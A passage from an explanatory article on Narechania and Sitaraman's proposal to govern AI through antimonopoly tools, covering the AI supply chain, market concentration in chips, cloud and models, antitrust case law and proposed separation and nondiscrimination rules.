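# Narechania and Sitaraman's Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence

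## The article and its account of the AI supply chain

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that too few firms control the chips, computing power and models behind artificial intelligence. They propose to govern these firms in advance, with rules like those long applied to railroads, telephone companies and electric utilities, and to add publicly run alternatives. Narechania and Sitaraman start with the structure of the industry, whereas most of the debate about AI regulation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 concerned the behaviour of AI systems, such as biased decisions, false statements and dangerous uses. They suspect that the industry's structure causes part of this behaviour.

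### The authors and the article's history

Narechania, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, came to AI from telecommunications law. According to Silicon Flatirons' profile *Tejas Narechania*, he has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science and served in 2012 and 2013 as special counsel at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and internet networks. There he advised on network neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. His 2022 article *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* asked whether some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. He concluded that some may be, where a system is expensive to develop and optimise and has strong network effects, so that each new user makes the product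 better for the rest. In such markets, he argued, public oversight typically works better than competition. The joint article draws on that finding, but most of its proposals require only an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers.

Ganesh Sitaraman, of Vanderbilt University, contributed many of the article's legal tools. His Vanderbilt page lists *The Public Option* (2019), a book with Anne Alstott on government services that operate alongside private ones, and *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022), a casebook with Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand. He also worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren, most recently as a senior adviser to her 2020 presidential campaign. He directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre that drafts policy proposals.

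Narechania and Sitaraman first released the article as a working paper in October 2023, together with a short policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The launch had a political purpose. Sitaraman's team briefed staff at the White House, in Congress and at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, and Sitaraman took part in a Senate forum on AI that November, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. The *Yale Law & Policy Review* published the finished article in 2024. By then the authors had added a section on why freely downloadable models would not fix the oligopoly, and had removed a separate heading on entry restrictions and licensing, which the brief had recommended partly to keep unsafe models off the market.

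### Basic terms

Narechania and Sitaraman define antimonopoly tools as policies that address "the economic, political, and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies". One is antitrust law, under which agencies and private parties sue over mergers and abuses of market power. The others in the article are industrial policy (which they limit to public investment in domestic production), public options, user-owned cooperatives, and the law of networks, platforms and utilities, or NPU law. The definition also covers problems that involve no antitrust violation, such as a whole country's dependence on one factory.

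NPU law is the body of rules for industries such as railroads, telephones, electricity and banking. The name is recent. In The Regulatory Review's *Reviving the Law of Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022), Sitaraman and his casebook co-authors list older ones, including "regulated industries", "public utilities law" and "the law of common carriers". They say the field all but disappeared from study after the last third of the twentieth century, when both American parties came to distrust public administration and to trust markets to regulate themselves. The casebook revives the field and extends it to payment systems and computer operating systems, which earlier textbooks had left out. The policy brief explains that parts of the AI industry might belong there too, because they provide inputs that other businesses need, people want them as a means to something else, and they combine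 high capital costs with network effects and economies of scale.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between ex ante rules, which bind firms before harm occurs, and ex post enforcement, which responds to harm case by case. Suppose a cloud company charges rival AI developers more than it charges its own AI division. Under antitrust law, an agency or a rival would have to sue, prove a violation and wait for the courts. An ex ante rule requiring equal prices would make the price difference unlawful from the day the rule took effect, and the dispute would mostly be about whether the prices really differed. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice because, as Narechania and Sitaraman accept, big antitrust cases have also deterred misconduct by firms that nobody sued.

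### From a chatbot request to a chip

People in the industry call the AI supply chain the "technology stack". Narechania and Sitaraman divide it into four layers: applications, models, cloud computing and hardware. They illustrate these with a request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI. The user types the request into ChatGPT, which is an application, and ChatGPT passes it to a model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The model runs in the data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made.

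Applications are the part of the chain that the public sees, and new ones appear constantly. Their developers differ in how much they depend on other companies. OpenAI owns both ChatGPT and the model underneath it. A company that sells patent-drafting software built on GPT owns only the application, and its supplier could launch a competing product. Developers of customer-service chatbots have built on Meta's Llama model, which they can download, so they don't need a model company's cooperation from day to day, though they still need chips and usually a cloud provider.

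The model layer consists of data, models, and the means of access to them. Developers gather text, images or records and store them in loosely organised "data lakes" or more structured "data warehouses". Some data costs little. To train GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text a few characters long) from sources that included years of web pages, two online collections of books and English Wikipedia. Other data is expensive or exclusive. Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, partly for its health data. Even free data usually needs cleaning and labelling before developers can use it.

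Training turns the data into a model, which is roughly a statistical representation of it. A language model represents which tokens tend to follow which. After "Jack and", for example, the word "Jill" is likely and "Heather" is not. A foundation model is a large, general model of this kind on which developers can build many applications. Training is the costly stage. Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one early version of Llama. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a narrower purpose, costs a tiny fraction of that. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Each request also costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training, but millions of requests a day add up to a large bill.

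Outside developers reach a foundation model through a model hub or an API. A hub such as Hugging Face is a website where they can download the model, including its weights, the numerical values produced by training. They can then alter the model and run it on machines of their choice. An API (application programming interface) lets them send requests to the model while its owner keeps the weights. The owner sets the price and conditions, and can refuse a customer. A company that puts weights on a hub gives up most of that control, except what its licence reserves.

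Cloud computing customers rent hardware that another firm owns, connecting over the internet to its warehouses of servers, storage and cables. Cloud companies sell finished programs such as Google Docs ("software as a service"), tools for programmers ("platform as a service"), and basic processing, storage and networking ("infrastructure as a service"). Narechania and Sitaraman concentrate on infrastructure because models and applications both run on it. They compare it to a utility, as the computer scientist John McCarthy did in 1961 when he suggested that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system.

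Chips are at the bottom of the stack. Developers mostly train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for images and which suit AI because they perform many calculations at once. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) do a narrower range of tasks very fast but adapt poorly when the software changes. Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Manufacturers need lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, at up to $200 million each, to print the smallest circuits. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate from early 2023 that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers with eight GPUs each to offer ChatGPT to every user of its search engine, Bing. They also cite a price of $200,000 per server, which would bring the total to about $4 billion.

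A firm that operates at two or more layers is vertically integrated. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote the article, Google already operated at all four. A question to its chatbot could run through a Google application, a Google model, a Google data centre and a Google-designed chip. Microsoft had similar reach through Azure, its chip projects and its investment in OpenAI.

Narechania and Sitaraman believe that theirs is the first account in legal scholarship of the market structure of the whole AI stack, which seems a fair claim. The number of layers in the stack is a convention. They took their diagram from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they cite an Intel Capital analysis that counts seven layers. Layers that help an investor sort companies may be hard to write into law. For example, a rule that keeps cloud companies out of the model business needs a boundary between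 the two, but a company that rents out computing power with a ready-made model is in both businesses.

### Market shares, then and now

Most of the article's figures date from 2021 to 2023. Press reports cited in the article put Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at between 80 and 95 percent. TSMC had 58.5 percent of the chip-manufacturing market in 2022, and Samsung had 15.8 percent. TSMC's share is not specific to AI and probably understates its position in the most advanced chips, which only TSMC and Samsung could make. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the months after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, repeated the ranking without percentages. It described ASML as alone in its market, TSMC as "far and away" the leading manufacturer, and Nvidia as the dominant designer.

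The cloud market has changed more visibly. Narechania and Sitaraman put Amazon's share above 30 percent, and near 40 in some counts, with Microsoft near 20 and Google further behind. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports from Synergy's data that Amazon lost three percentage points over the following year and Google gained three, which would put them near 26 and 16 percent. Microsoft's share fell from 21 percent at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, to 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*.

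| Market | The authors' figures | Later position | Source for the later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia 80–95% (2023) | Nvidia dominant (2025) | Sitaraman |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC 58.5%, Samsung 15.8% (2022) | TSMC dominant (2025) | Sitaraman |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML the only maker | ASML the only maker (2025) | Sitaraman |
| Cloud: Amazon | Above 30% | About 26% (third quarter of 2026, inferred) | Haranas |
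| Cloud: Microsoft | Near 20% | 20% (second quarter of 2026) | Haranas |
| Cloud: Google | Below Microsoft | About 16% (third quarter of 2026, inferred) | Haranas |

Analysts define the cloud market differently, so the figures in the Amazon row do not establish that its share collapsed from 40 percent. Synergy's own series shows a smaller decline, from over 32 percent in 2021 to just under 30 percent in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025). The three leaders' combined share rose from 61 percent in late 2023 to 63 percent in late 2025, and the changes since then would leave it a little above 60 percent. All these figures cover every kind of cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the computing power for AI.

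New sellers have entered the cloud market, including "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out GPUs for AI. The largest, CoreWeave, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years and entered Synergy's list of the ten biggest cloud providers. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX had joined that list by the third quarter of 2026. Synergy had already counted OpenAI among the fastest-growing smaller providers. These entrants give customers more choice of supplier, but OpenAI and Anthropic also develop models, so their entry increases the number of firms that operate at both the cloud and model layers.

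Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had also begun to design their own chips by 2023. Google's is an ASIC called the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. A Meta executive quoted in the article said that designing its own chips gave the company "control at every layer of the stack". Google Cloud's sales grew by 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as Haranas reports in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026), and its management pointed to strong demand for TPUs. The four companies' chips are probably the most serious competition Nvidia faces, but three of the four companies are also the leaders of the cloud market, so less concentration in hardware could come with more vertical integration.

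### What the authors leave out

Narechania and Sitaraman write about market concentration and its harms, and do not offer a complete scheme for governing AI. In a footnote, they "emphatically" deny that these are the only problems or that the article ranks them against others. They want structural rules to complement direct regulation of what they call conduct harm, which is damage that an application does through its behaviour, such as biased or false output. They give no general method for deciding how much competition should count when it conflicts with another aim.

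Narechania and Sitaraman also leave open how their tools would become law. A legislature could enact any of them by statute. An agency could perhaps adopt some under its existing powers, by issuing a rule after public comment. Courts could perhaps impose others through the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case, which has for centuries required "common carriers" to serve all comers. Sitaraman and Ricks argued in a separate 2024 article that technology platforms should fall under that law. A statute needs a majority in the legislature, a court can strike down an agency rule or a new administration can repeal it, and judges can rule only on the cases brought to them.

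## The case for regulating market structure in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before AI companies do serious damage. Their case depends on four premises: that the concentration in the industry will last, that it does harm, that antitrust law alone can't deal with the harm, and that regulating now would help innovation more than hurt it. Critics have disputed all four. They have weakened the first the most, but their arguments against it apply mainly to models and much less to chips and cloud computing.

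### Whether concentration will last

The concentration would probably last if parts of the industry were natural monopolies, where splitting production between two firms raises the total cost. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms split Q into Q₁ and Q₂, then C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Economists call such costs subadditive. High fixed costs are the usual reason. A second railway beside the first doubles the cost of laying track, but if the first had room to spare, the two together carry no more freight.

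Narechania's 2022 article applied this idea to machine learning. Because a company pays for training only once, the average computing cost of an answer falls as use grows. A second company that trains a similar model has to pay for training again. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that one training run of GPT-3 cost $10 million to $12 million and that GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million. They conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, the market will support only one or a few foundation models.

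Much depends on the size of the market. As a made-up example, suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs 1 cent.

| Queries (invented figures) | Total cost with one firm | Total cost with two firms | Added by the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion | $12 billion | About 9% |

By the strict definition, both rows show a natural monopoly, because one firm is always $1 billion cheaper. But a rival with a slightly better product could probably overcome a 9 percent cost disadvantage, while a 50 percent one would be much harder to overcome.

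Narechania's other mechanism is a feedback loop in which user data improves the model. The first application on the market collects data from customers before any competitor can. Its owner uses the data to improve the application's answers, better answers attract more customers, and the lead grows.

Switching costs matter most in cloud computing. A customer that changes providers may have to rework its systems and hire people who know the new ones, and some providers charge "egress fees" for taking data out. Some businesses say even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to move.

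*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay in Headnotes, the online companion of the *Minnesota Law Review*, presents the most direct challenge. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argue that training is cheap compared with the market it opens. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to answer users' requests, and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. By those figures, a second firm would add about 17 percent to the total cost, which is closer to the second row of the table than the first.

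Goldstein and Salib also point to "fast followers", companies that match the best models some months later for far less money. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a model that is nearly as good can cost a small fraction as much to train. Better methods lower the cost further. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research behind the model, but they reply that later companies can copy the result without repeating the research.

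Goldstein and Salib also doubt the data loop. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This depends more on good practice problems than on having many customers. User data could become important again for tasks without easily checked answers, a possibility they don't rule out.

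The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* reaches a similar view with a different argument: new companies can license data, buy it or collect it from the web, and a smaller set of suitable data often beats a larger set of poor data. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed GPT-4. However, few companies with good models had won many customers. The paper also reports that in January 2025 ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI's models, still had about 74 percent of the chatbot market.

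Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, work out when the loop would produce a single winner. In their mathematical model, each company's capability grows with computing power and data and loses value as rivals advance. If companies learn from user data fast enough relative to how quickly that data goes stale, a small lead grows until one company takes the market. Below that threshold, several can coexist. A leader that stops investing loses its position quickly in either case.

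The market in 2026 seems to be below the threshold. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). According to a congressional report, American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap and work well (covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

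It is hard to see a natural monopoly in models here. An oligopoly at the frontier is easier to see, since Goldstein and Salib themselves count only about four companies there, and most of the antimonopoly proposals require only an oligopoly. Goldstein and Salib also set aside chips and cloud computing, though they agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated and say they don't know how the leading firms will fare. For clarity, they leave out vertical integration as well. That is a large omission, because Narechania and Sitaraman worry most that a company with power over chips or cloud services will use it against model and application companies.

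### Whether open models solve the problem

Narechania and Sitaraman give four reasons to doubt the obvious argument against regulation, which is that downloadable models can keep the market competitive without it. Some of these reasons have held up better than others.

"Open" models vary in how open they are. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, requires Meta's approval for products with more than 700 million users. But that clause restricts only the largest companies, and developers now have other models to choose from.

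Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that open models do nothing to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing. Of their reasons, this one is the least weakened by the evidence about cheap models. A free model still needs hardware to run on, and none of that evidence shows that the hardware has become easier to get from other suppliers.

Their third reason is that the big companies could use their control of the lower layers to drive out firms that rely on open models, by favouring or bundling their own products. They give examples from older software. Amazon launched a database service that competed with the open-source MongoDB, and the Firefox browser lost ground to browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft. Narechania and Sitaraman expected that open models "may quickly fall behind" integrated ones. They have not fallen far behind so far, as Goldstein and Salib put the gap at about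 six months. But a good open model could still fail to reach customers, since Microsoft can put its preferred model in front of everyone who uses Office.

Finally, Narechania and Sitaraman warn that dominant firms can use open software to extend their power. Google did so with Android, and Meta benefits when researchers build on PyTorch, its free tool for developing models. The warning may also apply to Alibaba, a cloud company that releases the Qwen models. It fits DeepSeek less well, since it had no comparable platform to protect. Whatever the owner's motive, people who have downloaded a model can keep using it, so the motive matters mostly for whether the owner releases the next version.

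### What harm concentration does

Narechania and Sitaraman describe four kinds of harm: economic abuse, fragile supply, inequality and political power. The evidence for economic abuse is the most concrete, and nearly all of it concerns chips and cloud services. They report that Amazon's cloud business could earn margins of around 30 percent, and that TSMC gave Apple priority over makers of networking and PC chips during a shortage. Several software companies complained that Amazon had copied products they ran on its cloud. In 2023 Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that used its search data to train their own AI.

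These cases differ in seriousness. A high margin does not prove abuse, and Apple may simply have been a better customer. The complaints about copying are closer to the harm in question, but they concern databases and other ordinary software.

Much of the article's discussion of models is prediction. For example, a model company could charge outside developers more than it charges its own application division, or give its own applications early access to a better model. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine Microsoft's Bing answering a question about weekend plans by recommending *Call of Duty*, a game Microsoft owns. They concede that ASML has not obviously abused its monopoly in advanced lithography machines.

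Supply is already fragile, though the worst consequences are still hypothetical. The US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one cloud provider could affect many financial firms at once. A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips. Narechania and Sitaraman also imagine a flawed diagnostic model that doctors everywhere rely on in a pandemic. More competition would help with the diagnostic model, but it would not by itself help with Taiwan, because three chip manufacturers on the island would be as vulnerable to a blockade as one. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore also want production in more places.

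Narechania and Sitaraman expect the gains from AI to be distributed unequally, with a few firms and a few rich countries taking most of them. Goldstein and Salib offer a scenario in which the opposite happens. World output grows by 10 percent a year to $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion in revenue. Competition holds their margins to 1 percent, so each earns $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google earns today, and the rest of the gain goes elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib present this only as a possibility and note that a monopolist in another part of the supply chain, such as chips, could capture the money instead.

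The claim about political power has better support, though the research behind it is not about AI. Narechania and Sitaraman cite political scientists who found that when wealthy Americans and the majority disagree, policy usually matches what the wealthy want. It seems reasonable to expect that very rich AI companies and their owners would have similar influence. It is much less certain that a handful of models would also narrow public debate.

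Narechania and Sitaraman give two examples of how weak competition could also worsen conduct harms. The maker of a dominant cancer-diagnosis program has less reason to improve its accuracy, and police may keep using a biased facial recognition system if its owner has driven out the alternatives. They caution that competition might not fix such problems. One difficulty is that companies compete to please buyers, and the buyer of a facial recognition system is the police department, not the people the system misidentifies.

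Goldstein and Salib object that some market power is beneficial. They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, for the idea that innovation is greatest where firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from an advance. Companies at the frontier earn high profits for a few months, then fast followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to innovate again. This is a good argument about models, but it depends on the profits being temporary, and nobody has shown that ASML's will be.

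### Whether antitrust law is enough

Three Supreme Court decisions make it hard for AI companies' rivals and customers to win the cases they would most want to bring. *Brooke Group* (1993) concerned predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out a competitor. The Court required plaintiffs to show that the seller would probably recover its losses later, which is difficult to prove while prices are still low.

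In *Trinko* (2004) the Court refused to use antitrust law to make Verizon share its telephone network on better terms, reasoning that forced sharing may discourage investment. It neither accepted nor rejected the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist must give competitors access to something they need and can't feasibly build. In *linkLine* (2009) rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, and therefore no duty to offer prices that would let them compete. An AI model company could use the same defence if it charged application developers a high price and undercut them with its own application.

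Narechania and Sitaraman also see practical problems with relying on lawsuits. Agencies have limited staff and must sue one company at a time. A private company may not want to sue the supplier of its chips or computing power. Judges usually know less about the technology than a specialist agency would, and precedents are slow to change.

The Mercatus Center argues that existing antitrust law is flexible enough to stop abuses if they appear, and that rules made in advance would also prevent useful conduct. The government's case against Google's search business is a good test of this view. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken the law by paying billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies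 Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case* (2025) reports that he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or its Android operating system. He also let Google keep paying for default placement. But he ordered it to share some search-index and user-interaction data with "Qualified Competitors", with oversight from a technical committee, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*.

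AI was one of his reasons for restraint. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He accepted that chatbots were not close to replacing Google search but thought they might yet transform the market.

In July 2026 government lawyers asked the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, more than six years after the government sued, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

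Lawyers disagree about the result. Vaheesan, whose organisation filed briefs for the government, thinks that Mehta let Google keep the means it had used to break the law. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, finds that the remedies mostly fit the violation and that Mehta was right to refuse a breakup. Even if Mehta chose well, the case supports the claim that antitrust is slow. It is weaker evidence that the law is too narrow, since the government won by challenging Google's distribution contracts, and *Brooke Group*, *Trinko* and *linkLine* do not block that kind of claim.

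The data-sharing order also resembles the access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman would impose in advance. Antitrust law can evidently produce such a rule, though for one company and about five years after the complaint. Google and the government are still fighting over what the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, and companies would presumably fight over a rule made in advance too.

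A second case ended similarly. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally maintained its power in online advertising technology. In September 2026, she declined to break up that business. American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

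### Innovation and the cost of waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman's last premise is that the present market structure already slows innovation, because a dominant cloud or model company can copy, undercut or exclude the smaller firms that depend on it. This reverses the usual complaint that regulation slows innovation. Investors call the area around a dominant company the "kill zone", and the economists Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales have modelled how investors come to avoid startups there.

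Narechania and Sitaraman's historical example is the early internet. American rules separated the companies that carried data from those that offered services over the network, and required the carriers to treat the services equally. They credit these rules with helping internet applications grow as fast as they did. The example is suggestive, but it is only one case, and many other things also helped the internet grow. They admit that a related question, whether cable companies should have had to open their networks to rival internet providers, never had a clear technical answer. The cable companies said they needed control to make the service work well, but they also stood to profit from that control.

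There is little sign of a kill zone around the leading model companies. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026, although some of that money came from industry insiders, including Amazon and Nvidia. Small application companies are more exposed. Zhang and Zhang describe a "Wrapper Trap", in which an application loses its value because general models become able to do the same job. Equal-treatment rules would not prevent this, and it could put off investors even if every model company treated outside developers fairly.

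Narechania and Sitaraman's argument against waiting comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to the Collingridge dilemma, regulators know too little about a new technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, its owners are too powerful to control. Narechania and Sitaraman stress the owners' growing power. Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer, focus on how little regulators know early on, and would let companies experiment freely and deal with harms as they arise.

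Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts disagree about how AI will improve, so a regulator that set quality standards would be betting on one path when the industry needs to try many. They mean the strictest kind of utility regulation, in which the government accepts a single supplier and controls its prices and quality. Several of the antimonopoly proposals are much milder, but the railway example that Goldstein and Salib use applies more widely. Trucks took away much of the railways' cost advantage from the 1920s, but the regulation continued after the monopoly that had justified it was gone.

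Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure is stable even though the technology changes quickly. Events since 2023 have partly contradicted them. The user-data loop was one of their main reasons to expect lasting concentration in models, but within about two years developers had found a way to improve models that depended much less on it. If a rule had forced model companies to share user data in 2023, it might have been expensive and achieved little. ASML's position, however, has hardly changed. That makes early regulation easier to defend for chips and cloud computing than for models, but even there Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chip companies from cloud companies, because designing chips and cloud systems together may have real benefits.

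## The proposed rules and where each would apply

The article describes each tool in a page or two and gives no statutory text. Much of the detail came later from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman's centre, and especially from Asad Ramzanali, who directs its work on AI and technology policy. His papers on cloud computing and on models include draft legislation, which makes it easier to see how the rules would affect companies.

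### Structural separation

Structural separation bars a company in one line of business from operating in another. Narechania and Sitaraman take as their model the Hepburn Act of 1906, under which American railroads could not, with one exception, carry goods from companies in which they had a stake. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to give its own coal the best service and the lowest rates, and separating the two businesses removes that reason.

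In AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would mainly separate cloud computing from the layers above it. A cloud company would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no model or application of its own to favour. They leave open whether a cloud company could also own a chip business. If so, Google could keep its cloud and its TPU chips but not its Gemini models.

Narechania and Sitaraman favor separation mostly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to find out whether a cloud company owns a model business, and doesn't have to examine its prices and waiting lists. But someone first has to define which services must be separated. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, would separate infrastructure and platform services from the models, applications and finished software that depend on them. He keeps infrastructure and platform services together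 because he thinks nobody can separate them cleanly today. Under his proposal, the separated companies could not share staff or directors. An agency would assign individual products, of which Amazon alone listed 356, to one side or the other, but companies would have to separate even if the agency had not yet acted.

Ramzanali exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company runs for its own use, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. He sets no minimum size for the companies covered. That choice looks more harmful now than in 2025, because some model developers have since begun to sell computing power. They would have to give up one business or the other, which could remove some of the newest competitors to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company that valued its models more than its cloud could also reserve its data centres for its own use, leaving less computing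 power for everyone else.

The main economic objection is that integration can lower prices. Suppose one cloud company with no costs supplies one model company whose only cost is the cloud service, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. An integrated company would maximise its profit, P(100 − P), by charging 50. If the two are separate and the cloud company charges w per unit, the model company adds its own markup and charges (100 + w)/2. The cloud company earns the most by setting w at 50, so customers pay 75.

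| Structure (invented figures) | Price to customers | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Separate cloud and model monopolies | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| Cloud monopoly, many competing model companies | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Economists call this double marginalisation, and it is a common reason to prefer rules about conduct, which keep the company intact but forbid it to discriminate. The loss disappears in the last row because competition prevents model companies from adding a markup. Competition among models is fairly strong now, so the extra markup would probably be small. It is harder to say how much engineering would suffer if cloud and model teams worked for different companies. The example also leaves out the reason for separating them, which is that an integrated company may overcharge rival model developers or restrict their access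 to computing power.

### Nondiscrimination, open access and rate regulation

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company stay integrated but requires it to treat similar customers alike, including its own divisions. It usually comes with an open access rule, which requires the company to serve anyone who asks, with limited exceptions. Historically, regulated companies also had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and charge only those prices. Without a rule on price, a company could comply with a duty to serve by quoting a price nobody could pay.

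Narechania and Sitaraman think these rules could apply at several layers. The rules could require chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally, at least while chips are scarce, and cloud companies to accept all comers at uniform public prices. They could also cover commercial data stores, foundation models and APIs. In *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania likewise recommends equal terms for access to proprietary models and hardware.

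Narechania and Sitaraman consider these rules second best for preventing self-preferencing, because a regulator has to monitor what companies do, either by auditing prices and service or by relying on complaints from customers who may be afraid to offend their supplier.

Equal prices alone would not stop the kind of price squeeze that the Supreme Court allowed in *linkLine*. Suppose a model costs its owner $20 per unit to run. The owner charges every application $100, including its own, and sells its own application for $95. An independent application that matches the $95 price loses $5 per unit. The owner's application division shows the same loss on paper, but the $100 only moves between divisions, and the company as a whole makes $75 per unit. The regulator would also have to check that the owner's retail price covered its wholesale price.

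Separation would end that trick, but nondiscrimination rules would still be needed. A cloud company with no model business could still favour one outside model company over another. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission found a large cloud provider had given a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve a big model developer it had partnered with. A ban on common ownership alone would not prevent such an arrangement.

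A separated monopolist could also charge everyone the same excessive price. Rate regulation lets a regulator set the price instead, usually high enough to cover costs and a reasonable return on the money invested. For AI, that price would depend heavily on how long chips stay useful. A $10 billion data centre costs $2 billion a year if it lasts five years and $3.3 billion if it lasts three, and the regulator would have to guess how long it will last.

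Ramzanali's neutrality rule would require cloud companies to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusals, but it would not set prices. It would ban egress fees, priority for preferred customers when supply is short, and the use of customers' private data to copy their products. It would also ban free credits and discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Banning credits could hurt some of the companies he wants to help, since the credits that tie a startup to Amazon also pay its first computing bills.

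### The Windsurf case

Windsurf made a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By default, the agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude that Windsurf had fine-tuned. By April 2025 Windsurf's annualised revenue was $100 million, and in early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end Windsurf's API access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

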